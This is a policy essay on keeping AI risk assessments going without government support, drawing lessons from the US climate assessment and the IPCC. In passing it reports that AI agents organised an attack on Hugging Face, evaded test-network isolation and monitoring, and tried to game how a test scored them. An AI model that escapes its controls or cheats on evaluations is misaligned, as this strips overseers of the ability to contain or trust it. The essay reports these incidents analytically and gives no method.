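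Assessors can often avoid choosing a single frame by keeping one full report and writing short guides to it for different readers. The IPCC publishes fact sheets for regions and for subjects such as health and cities. A defence ministry could get four pages on cyber-attacks and stolen models, and an education ministry four pages on children. Every sentence in both guides would refer back to the same chapters. If a government objected to one guide, the rest of the assessment would be unaffected.

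### Questions to ask before changing the frame

- Whom is the change meant to persuade? If the answer is the public, the likely gain is a few percentage points at most. If it is a particular official, someone should find out whether that official dislikes the word "safety" or the whole idea of an outside body judging AI.
- Has anyone tested the new wording on people who will also hear the other side's reply?
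- Which findings in the last edition would no longer fit, and who has agreed to cover them? Bengio's team could point readers to the UN panel when it dropped bias and privacy. "Another department" is a much weaker answer if that department can't see unreleased models.
- Could the authors still publish their evidence, or would some of it become classified? They should settle this in writing before they accept money or data from a security agency.
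- Would experts from rival countries still be willing, and allowed, to take part?
- Does the remedy that the frame suggests also reduce the original risk? Filters on a coal power station don't, and neither do age checks on a chatbot that can help someone build a weapon.
- Will readers be able to compare the next edition with the last? Authors can change a heading without much harm, but if they also change what they count, nobody will know whether the risk has grown.
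- What happens if the government changes again? A report written entirely in one administration's vocabulary may look partisan to the next one, even if its authors chose the words only to survive.

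## Continuing the work when a government withdraws or takes over

Reframing an assessment can't help once the government has dismissed its authors, as happened with the sixth US National Climate Assessment (NCA6) in April 2025. The United States was also withdrawing from the IPCC. Scientists and former officials responded in three main ways: two scientific societies opened their journals to the dismissed authors, laid-off staff rebuilt a government website, and universities put forward American authors for the IPCC. These efforts saved most of the published work and kept many of the authors working, but they couldn't replace the federal money or the legal authority.

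### The US Climate Collection

The American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society (AMS) acted within days. On 2 May 2025 they invited scientists to submit papers on climate change in the United States to a special collection across more than 29 journals, later named the US Climate Collection (AGU and AMS, 2025). Authors propose a paper and suggest up to three journals. Five organisers, including Robert Kopp of Rutgers, screen the proposals and choose a journal for each, which then peer reviews the manuscript as usual. The papers are free to read, and authors who have lost a job or a grant can ask the societies to reduce or waive the publication fee.

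The first paper, *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026), appeared in *Earth's Future* and the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. It drew on 175 climate scientists, many of whom had worked on earlier national assessments, according to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), which cites NBC News. The scientists picked subjects in which research had advanced since the 2023 assessment (NCA5) and identified questions that still need study. The subjects include heatwaves that coincide with wildfire smoke, indirect economic losses and risks to farming, according to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*.

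NCA6 would have helped a county engineer work out how much rain a new drain must carry, whereas this paper mainly helps future assessors decide what to cover. The claim that the societies "published the report anyway" therefore goes too far, and the societies don't make it themselves. AGU and AMS's *U.S. Climate Collection*, the project's website, describes the project as "not itself an assessment" and no substitute for one. In Freedman (2025), *Earth science societies take on US climate report*, AGU's president compared it to a library that will grow over time.

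No official can stop a journal from publishing, but a library of journal papers covers only what people choose to write about. The US Fifth National Climate Assessment (NCA5) had a chapter on each of ten regions, and its organisers had to find authors for the Northern Great Plains whether or not anyone volunteered. An open call may leave a region out, and nobody has to reconcile two papers that disagree. The review is also narrower, because journal referees judge one paper at a time, while NCA5's reviewers could comment on the whole report.

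The first paper took almost a year and a half. *After Trump dismisses hundreds of scientists working on climate report*, from CBS News, had reported the societies' estimate that the full catalogue would probably take months or even years. The paper may soon have a use its authors might not have planned. If the government publishes its own NCA6, reviewers will have a peer-reviewed list of subjects that a competent edition should probably cover.

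### Climate.gov becomes Climate.us

Climate.gov, a public information site run by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), had nearly a million visitors a month, according to an interview broadcast by WFDD (2025). The government laid off the site's full-time staff in early 2025 and redirected its address to another NOAA site that June. Rebecca Lindsey, the site's former editor, said "They hid the front door" in Glabicki (2026), *Former NOAA Employees Revive Climate Site Shut by Trump Administration*.

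Lindsey and a handful of former colleagues spent 12 months rebuilding 15 years' worth of articles, data displays and teaching materials, according to Food Tank's *Climate.gov is back with a new name from employees fired by Trump* (2026). They launched the full version of Climate.us, a nonprofit site, in June 2026. Axios reported in *Ex-NOAA staffers rebuild Climate.gov* (2026) that the group had raised about $250,000 from more than 2,500 people and that over 80 scientists had volunteered to check the content. The organisers said they still could not access some of the old information.

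The site also hosts a complete copy of the *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Crimmins, 2023), with a notice that the content is unaltered and that the site is not an official government website. The copy became much more valuable in August 2026, when the White House proposed to amend the assessment, because anyone could check the officials' account of its scenarios against the original instead of taking a critic's word for any mistakes.

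Readers still have to trust Climate.us that the copy is exact. Archivists can solve this with a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even a comma produces a different string. If several libraries record the fingerprint on the day a report comes out, anyone can later check a copy against it, whoever hosts the copy.

University libraries had preserved some of the older material before anyone needed it. The University of North Texas captured the climate programme's website on 30 December 2016, three weeks before President Trump first took office. The capture includes a draft chapter on research needs that the U.S. Global Change Research Program (2013) prepared for government review. The University of California, Santa Barbara, hosts the finished chapter, *Research Needs for Climate and Global Change Assessments*. Readers can therefore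 compare the two versions without requesting either from the government.

### American authors for the IPCC

The IPCC accepts nominations from observer organisations as well as governments, and several American universities already had observer status when their government stopped nominating authors. The universities formed an alliance, hosted by AGU, that invited scientists to apply and nominated candidates to the IPCC in spring 2025. The IPCC's bureaux then chose from these candidates in the same way as from all the others.

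This restored much of the American contribution, but it did little to help scientists at federal agencies, who would have needed their employer's permission. Universities also have to find travel money for several years.

Universities couldn't replace the American delegation either. The administration dismissed the State Department staff who dealt with the IPCC, according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back*. An American author can still explain a finding at an approval session, but only a government can block a change to the summary or help settle the publication dates.

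The universities could act quickly because the IPCC had long allowed organisations other than governments to nominate authors. If the IPCC had accepted nominations only from governments, it would have had to change its rules by consensus, and one hostile government could have blocked the change.

### What outside groups couldn't replace

No law requires federal agencies to use the Collection or Climate.us, and officials can ignore a journal article without giving a reason. The 1990 Act doesn't require agencies to follow the official assessment either, but its findings were awkward to ignore because the agencies' own staff had helped write it.

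An official report is also easier to use as evidence in court than a journal article. In American civil cases, judges can normally admit the findings of a legally authorised government investigation as a public record, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Lawyers usually have to introduce a journal article through an expert witness, whom the other side can question. Lawyers might claim the same advantage for an NCA6 written by climate sceptics, and their opponents would then need the archive and the Collection to show why a judge shouldn't trust it.

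Courts sometimes rely on outside bodies. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which established that the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate greenhouse gases, the Supreme Court cited the National Academy's 2001 review of climate science. The justices noted that the agency regarded the review as objective and independent. Such an admission would be harder to find for a report the government had never requested.

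Outside bodies also attract political attacks once judges start to use their work. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes attacks by allies of the fossil fuel industry on research that measures how far climate change has worsened individual disasters. The National Academies made themselves an easier target with a chapter on climate science in a reference manual for judges. Pielke's *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, which draws on emails released by a House committee, reports that they invited a lawyer whose firm represents cities suing oil companies to write the chapter. The judiciary's research centre had the lawyer removed as an author because of a possible conflict of interest, but he kept helping with the text. Pielke is a longstanding critic of such research and the committee was hostile, but neither excuses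 an undisclosed contributor. Bodies independent of government still need rules on conflicts of interest.

Climate.us raised $250,000, only about 3% of what the climate programme's small coordinating office received in 2020. Federal spending on global change research reached $4.3 billion in 2023, according to The New Republic, and some of it paid for satellites and ocean instruments that no group of volunteers could run. If those satellites and instruments stop operating, the missing measurements can't be collected later.

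A larger private effort, the Climate Reserve, has tens of millions of dollars. Grist's *Trump cut their climate jobs. This secretive network found them new ones* reports that the Reserve has funded more than two dozen jobs for climate experts and revived several federal projects, including EJScreen, an online map of pollution. By comparison, *Experts axed by Trump keep climate information flowing* (Collins, 2026) puts job losses across federal science agencies at 100,000, though many of those jobs had nothing to do with climate.

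The Climate Reserve keeps some of its projects secret because many of the people involved still depend on federal grants. That is sensible for a jobs network, but an assessment has to name its funders. Secrecy would be especially damaging for AI assessors, whom David Sacks has already accused of belonging to a network of wealthy donors.

### Evidence about AI without a government institute

The dismissed climate authors still had their evidence after they lost their posts. An AI assessor who loses a government sponsor could lose the evidence as well as the post, because AI companies often give government institutes access that they don't give to anyone else.

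| Evidence | How outsiders could get it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of models that anyone can download | Run the models on their own computers | Cost; the strongest models are often not available this way |
| Behaviour of other released models | Pay for access like any customer | Companies may suspend accounts that make dangerous requests |
| Tests before release, or with safeguards switched off | Agreement with the company | The company can refuse or withdraw |
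| Records of an incident inside a company | Agreement, or a law that requires reporting | Commercial secrecy; summaries may omit details |
| Classified government tests | None, unless a government publishes them | National security |

Universities could do most of the work in the first two rows. They can also repeat a company's published tests to check the results. Researchers have asked AI companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith, which would burden the companies little and make universities much more useful. But universities would still see most new models only after their release.

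Independent evaluators sometimes get more access. METR could describe how hundreds of AI agents organised the attack on Hugging Face because it had records of their actions and messages to one another. It had no legal right to such records, so a company that disliked one investigation could refuse to help with the next. An evaluator that depends on invitations may also soften its criticism to be invited back. Contracts would reduce this risk if they guaranteed access for several years and let the evaluator publish without the company's approval.

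Other governments have stronger legal powers to obtain information. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can in some circumstances demand access to the most capable models on the European market and appoint independent experts to test them. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The rules give assessors a possible source of evidence that neither the UK nor the US government controls, but confidentiality limits what assessors could publish, and a company may delay scrutiny by releasing a model in Europe later than elsewhere. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A count of incidents would help assessors even if they couldn't tell which models were involved.

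National academies have no special access to AI models, but they could serve as a trusted store for test results. A company might agree to deposit its results with academies in two countries if the academies kept them private for six months. Assessors could read the results under the same conditions, and nobody could quietly change the figures afterwards. Companies would probably accept this more readily than immediate publication, though some results, such as those on biological weapons, might have to stay private for much longer.

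Delay is a bigger problem for AI assessments than for climate assessments. NCA5 will remain useful to planners for years, but a study of AI agents that began in spring 2025 and took as long as the Collection's first paper could easily have missed the break-ins of summer 2026. Archivists therefore need to save the tests themselves, including the tasks, software and scoring rules, so that others can run them on the next model. Several trusted hosts would have to keep some tasks private, because developers could train models on published tasks and make the scores meaningless.

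### Preparing before a sponsor leaves

AI assessors could make these preparations while their sponsors are still friendly. The list runs from most to least urgent, starting with what would be hard to recreate later.

1. Archive every edition on the day it appears, with its data, software and digital fingerprints. An open licence should allow anyone to copy it. US law puts most work by federal employees in the public domain, but British government publications are under copyright and need a licence.

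2. Arrange a second host in another country, under an institution that the main sponsor doesn't fund. It should control its own web address, because Climate.gov's users lost their way in when the government redirected the old one. Once a year, its staff should try to publish the whole report without help from the first host.

3. Build a reserve that covers at least a year's pay for a small core of editors and technical staff. The rebuilding of Climate.gov took that long. A body outside the sponsor's control should hold the money, publish the names of donors and limit how much any one of them can give.

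4. Sign agreements with authors before they start writing. Better terms than those of NCA6 would let authors keep their drafts, publish them if the sponsor cancels the report, and remove their names from altered text. The agreement should also settle who owns the report's title and what would trigger a move to the second host, such as the dismissal of the authors or a change to the text without their consent.

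5. Save reviewers' comments, authors' replies and a list of everyone who contributed to each chapter. Reviewers may need to stay anonymous in the public version. If a new team has these records, it can continue a half-finished review instead of starting again, and it can answer the accusation that somebody else secretly wrote the text.

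## Testing the two international AI reports against the climate record

The two international AI assessments have already had to work without the support of the United States, whose companies build most of the leading models. In February 2026, nine days apart, the US declined to back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report and voted against the membership of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. Both expert groups carried on, as the IPCC did after it lost American support, but they have had far less time to show they can last.

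### Two American refusals in nine days

The US Department of Commerce put its name to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, but would not sign the final version. Bengio confirmed this and said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

The department gave no reason. Officials may have disliked the findings, or they may have been pulling out of international work in general, since a month earlier the White House had listed 66 international bodies to leave. But later in February the United States signed the Delhi summit declaration, which does not contain the word "risk", so the report's subject probably mattered too.

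Other governments stayed. Bengio and colleagues list advisers nominated by 29 countries, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, and by the European Union, the OECD and the UN.

American officials were much more open about their objections to the UN panel. The UN General Assembly had created it in August 2025 without a vote. When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN account of the meeting. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. AP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

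Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She added that her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

The complaint about authority is misplaced, because the panel summarises research and can't dictate anything. The fear of authoritarian influence is slightly better founded. Two members are Chinese and one is Russian, and Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, of a conflict of interest. But three people out of 40 can't control the text. Lovelace's point about transparency was the strongest. Britain, which voted for the panel, made a similar one when it urged the members to publish their rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

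### What the American absence changed

The refusal in February had little visible effect on who wrote the Safety Report. At least ten of its 33 writers worked at American universities or think tanks, including Harvard, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and so did at least nine of its 24 senior advisers. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Only about 8% of the people writing the IPCC's next three volumes work at American institutions. The Safety Report's American writers did not need their government to nominate them, so the government could not exclude them by withholding nominations.

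It is harder to tell whether Washington's attitude affected the content. The subjects dropped from the second edition include bias and environmental impacts, which the Trump administration dislikes, so the cuts could look like an attempt to keep the Americans on board. But the writers left these subjects to the UN panel, and they kept a section on loss of control, which anyone trying to please officials who complained about "speculative risks" would have cut first.

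There is little evidence that either edition has been used. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, cited the first when he kept loss of control in the remit of the renamed AI Security Institute. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites the second in its preliminary report, for the "evidence dilemma" and for the danger that criminals will misuse models anyone can download. These citations show that informed people read the Safety Report, but not that it changed any government's decisions.

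The American refusal probably does the most damage here. US officials have little reason to quote a report that their administration would not sign, and the US government has more direct power over the leading AI companies than any other government.

### Results on the four tests

| Test | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Good so far. Two full editions came out about a year apart, with shorter updates between them, but no law or treaty requires another. | Promising but early. The Assembly requires a report every year, and the members' terms run until February 2029. |
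| Integrity of content | Strong. The writers decide on the text, and no government can change it. | Probably strong. The UN does not review or approve the findings, but the preliminary report doesn't explain how members settle disagreements. |
| Participation | Mixed. The US government left, while American researchers and companies stayed. | Mixed. Most voting governments supported the members, but the United States opposed them and only three governments appear among the donors. |
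| Use | Weak. A British minister and the UN panel cited it, but the Delhi declaration did not mention it. | Too early to judge. The panel has a guaranteed audience at a yearly UN meeting. |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a guaranteed audience at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting the General Assembly created in the same resolution as the panel. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July, so most delegates had less than a week to read it. The panel says its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

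On 21 September the panel released a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must remain under human "direction, insight and control", as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports. The declaration is weak evidence that governments used the panel's work. Diplomats usually agree such declarations well in advance, so a brief published that day is unlikely to have persuaded them. Citations in future negotiating papers or national laws would be better evidence.

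### Where each report could fail

The Safety Report depends heavily on Britain. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for the second edition, states that the UK government commissioned the report. Of the 14 people named in the secretariat, nine work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The British state also owns the copyright, though its open licence lets anyone copy and republish the text. A hostile minister could therefore harm the next edition much more than the one already published.

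The other five people in the secretariat work at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. If Britain withdrew, Mila would be the obvious place to continue the work, but the report would rely even more on Bengio.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. If he fell ill, or if opponents used his campaigning to discredit him, both assessments would suffer. The UN panel is better protected because it has a second co-chair, Maria Ressa, and 38 other members.

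The overlap also means that a minister who finds the same warning in both reports should not treat it as confirmation from two separate groups of experts. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the Safety Report, and the panel borrowed the idea of the evidence dilemma from that report. Climate assessors have an advantage here because the US National Climate Assessment and the IPCC have had different leaders and reviewers.

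The UN panel's weak point is its funding. In its preliminary report, it thanks four donors "without whom" it could not have done its work: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a foundation financed by the founder of eBay. Spain also helped to lead the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first meeting in person, so the panel could lose both a donor and one of its main diplomatic supporters if Spain's government changed. The IPCC survived the loss of its largest contributor partly because it had savings and many other contributors. The UN panel has so few donors that losing any one of them would affect its work sooner.

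More donors would help, but some would be riskier to accept than others. A UN (2025) draft of the panel's terms encouraged companies and foundations, as well as governments, to contribute, provided the contributions were public. Money from an AI company would make the panel easy to criticize, even if the company asked for nothing in return.

The Safety Report is also vulnerable because it depends on the summits that gave it a mandate. Each host chooses its own theme, so the writers can't count on an audience from one summit to the next. In a foreword to the second edition, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, looked forward to the report being "showcased" at the summit in India, but governments ignored it in the declaration they adopted there. The UN panel doesn't have this problem as long as the Global Dialogue continues, although the United States objects to the Dialogue too.

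### The dispute over the UN panel's independence

A week after the panel's preliminary report came out, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argued that the panel's members had not shown that they were independent of either governments or the AI industry. The paper, by five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, points out that the UN Secretary-General proposed the members, governments appointed them, and the date of the Global Dialogue determines when they publish. The researchers could not tell whether governments would also be able to filter the findings.

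On industry, they noted that the panel named its donors but not the size of their donations or any conditions attached. The panel also did not publish its members' financial interests. A month earlier, Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, had written for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies.

Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this is evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so they were unlikely to be trying to destroy it.

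The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is fairly well protected from government interference. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's September press release for the Hugging Face brief, added that UN staff do not direct the scientific work and that the findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Government delegations therefore cannot have figures removed, as several governments did with an IPCC summary in Berlin in 2014.

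UN staff are a harder case because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the panel's secretariat with help from other agencies, has policies of its own to promote. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to that office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The panel has tried to limit the problem by making the staff who help with drafting answer to its members on content and to the UN University on administrative matters.

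The panel can't control what senior UN officials say about its work. Its preliminary report recommends no policies, but at the launch Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). A sceptical minister may remember his advice and assume it came from the scientists.

The panel's safeguard against industry influence is much weaker. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but readers can't use disclosures that aren't published. At an event in September, panel member Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, criticised apocalyptic talk about AI and said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Some people will suspect her of defending her employer. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* shows that Ressa and Bengio made similar points at the same event, which suggests that Barral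 was giving a common scientific opinion. Published declarations and a rule on when members must stand aside would make it easier to defend her.

Tucker and colleagues compare three ways of handling experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review confidential forms. They want the panel to follow the medicines agency. This would hold the panel to a stricter standard than the IPCC, which seems justified because AI companies employ some of the panel's members, while few climate scientists work for oil companies.

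The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, 23 years after governments founded it and after a scandal had damaged its reputation. The UN panel was about four months old when the researchers criticised it. It can still publish its rules before anyone accuses a particular member.

The researchers also complain that the panel presents a "broad consensus" although its mandate is to record disagreements. This is mostly fair. The panel lists subjects on which the evidence is too weak for firm conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs, but it doesn't set out the positions of members who disagree. The researchers' complaint that the panel puts catastrophic risk ahead of existing harms is less convincing, because the preliminary report has separate sections on human rights, culture and child safety, and on health, education and agriculture.

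### How far AI resembles climate change

Some of what protected climate assessments depended on features of climate science and climate politics that AI doesn't share.

| How AI differs | Effect on an AI assessment | Climate lesson it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| The technology changes within months | More likely to be out of date, but easier to prove right | Long, repeated review protects a report |
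| Most of the research is new | More exposed to attack | An outside academy can confirm the findings |
| Companies hold much of the evidence | More exposed to pressure | Volunteers can continue without a government |
| No treaty needs the reports | Less exposed to deadlock, more to neglect | Negotiators will defend a report they need |
| Two countries dominate the industry | More exposed to a single withdrawal | An assessment can outlast a hostile government |

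#### Speed

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report 17 weeks later, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The IPCC spends longer than that on review alone. If the UN panel had copied the IPCC's procedure, its report would have described models that companies had already replaced.

Working this fast leaves less time for checking. The panel's reference list contains the 2026 Safety Report twice, under two numbers, which is harmless but suggests that nobody had much time to check it. Oweke notes that the panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version", and a serious mistake in such a document could do as much damage as the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers. The AI assessors therefore can't rely on long review to catch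 errors, and they need a quick, public way to correct them.

Fast change helps the AI reports in another respect. Climate scientists waited decades to see whether their projections were right, whereas the panel could examine a real case of agents escaping their controls, the attack on Hugging Face, about ten weeks after it happened. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's finding that several defences failed at once: the isolation of the test network, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response to the attack. Security engineers can act on that finding whatever they believe about superintelligence. The panel also separated what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and did not predict a severe loss of control.

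Short updates are probably the best compromise. Bengio's team published one in October 2025 and argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*.

#### The age of the research

Of the first 30 works in the panel's reference list, 21 date from 2025 or 2026 and only six from before 2024. Many are preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Climate assessors can draw on measurements and projections that others have checked for half a century.

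This makes it harder to repeat the National Academy's 2001 review, in which a committee that included a well-known critic could confirm the IPCC's findings because the basic science was settled. The most prominent AI researchers still disagree sharply about the risks. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears as nonsense.

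A committee that included all three could probably agree on what AI agents did in 2026, but not on how likely a catastrophe is. At the September event, Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate". If AI assessors keep the two apart, they could still benefit from an outside review of their statements about what is known. For the extrapolations, reviewers can at most confirm that the assessors have described the disagreement fairly.

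#### Who holds the evidence

The authors dismissed from the US climate assessment could keep working without their government, but AI assessors also depend on evidence that belongs to companies. Six of the first 30 works the UN panel cites are documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI about their own models and safety policies. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relies on what developers report even though it warns about developers testing their own systems.

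The brief on Hugging Face shows the difficulty. The UN panel described the agents' goal as "cheating" on the test, whereas METR had concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. The accounts overlap but differ in emphasis, and a scientist without access to the records of the attack can't judge which is better.

Governments can also cut off researchers' access to AI models, whereas no government can make the atmosphere unavailable to climate scientists. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide for 18 days. Researchers elsewhere presumably couldn't test either model then.

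AI researchers can repeat an experiment on any model they can download, which is one advantage they have over climate scientists, who have only one planet to observe. However, the most capable models often cannot be downloaded.

#### The missing treaty

Climate negotiators needed the IPCC's reports, and in 1996 that need helped protect its authors against accusations of fraud. No AI treaty gives governments a similar reason to defend Bengio's team or the UN panel. If a finance ministry wants to cut funding for either, few diplomats will object that they need the next report for their work.

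Without a treaty, governments also lack the main motive for the tactics that have deadlocked the IPCC. Saudi Arabia nominates an adviser to the Safety Report, but it has no power over the publication date and nothing obvious to gain from delay. The IPCC's deadlock is therefore a poor guide to the problems the AI assessments face now.

That could change if governments began negotiating an international institution to set AI standards, check compliance and bring states together when models reach dangerous capabilities. On 21 September Guterres drew attention to a call for governments to explore such an institution. Once negotiations began, governments would want to know which findings could be used against them. They might then demand the right to approve the text, and a table ranking countries or companies could become as contentious as the IPCC's income groups. It would make sense to put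 the experts' control over wording and dates in writing before negotiations start, while governments have little reason to object.

#### A concentrated industry

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates that the UN panel cites. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. By contrast, the United States produces little more than a tenth of the world's greenhouse gases. When the US government ignores an IPCC report, the governments responsible for most of the remaining emissions can still use it.

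The strongest lesson from the IPCC's history is that an assessment with many sponsors can survive the loss of one. Britain, Canada and 27 other countries can keep the Safety Report going without the United States, but its influence is much less likely to survive, because none of them has comparable US-level power over how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model. They can still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, prepare their hospitals and banks for attacks, and decide which systems their own officials may use. An edition written partly to inform those decisions would be useful whatever the US government did.

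The concentration of AI development in a few companies also makes it easier to accuse the experts of being too close to the industry, because these companies review the Safety Report, employ four members of the UN panel and supply both groups with data. But it also means assessors could obtain most of the evidence they lack through agreements with perhaps half a dozen companies.
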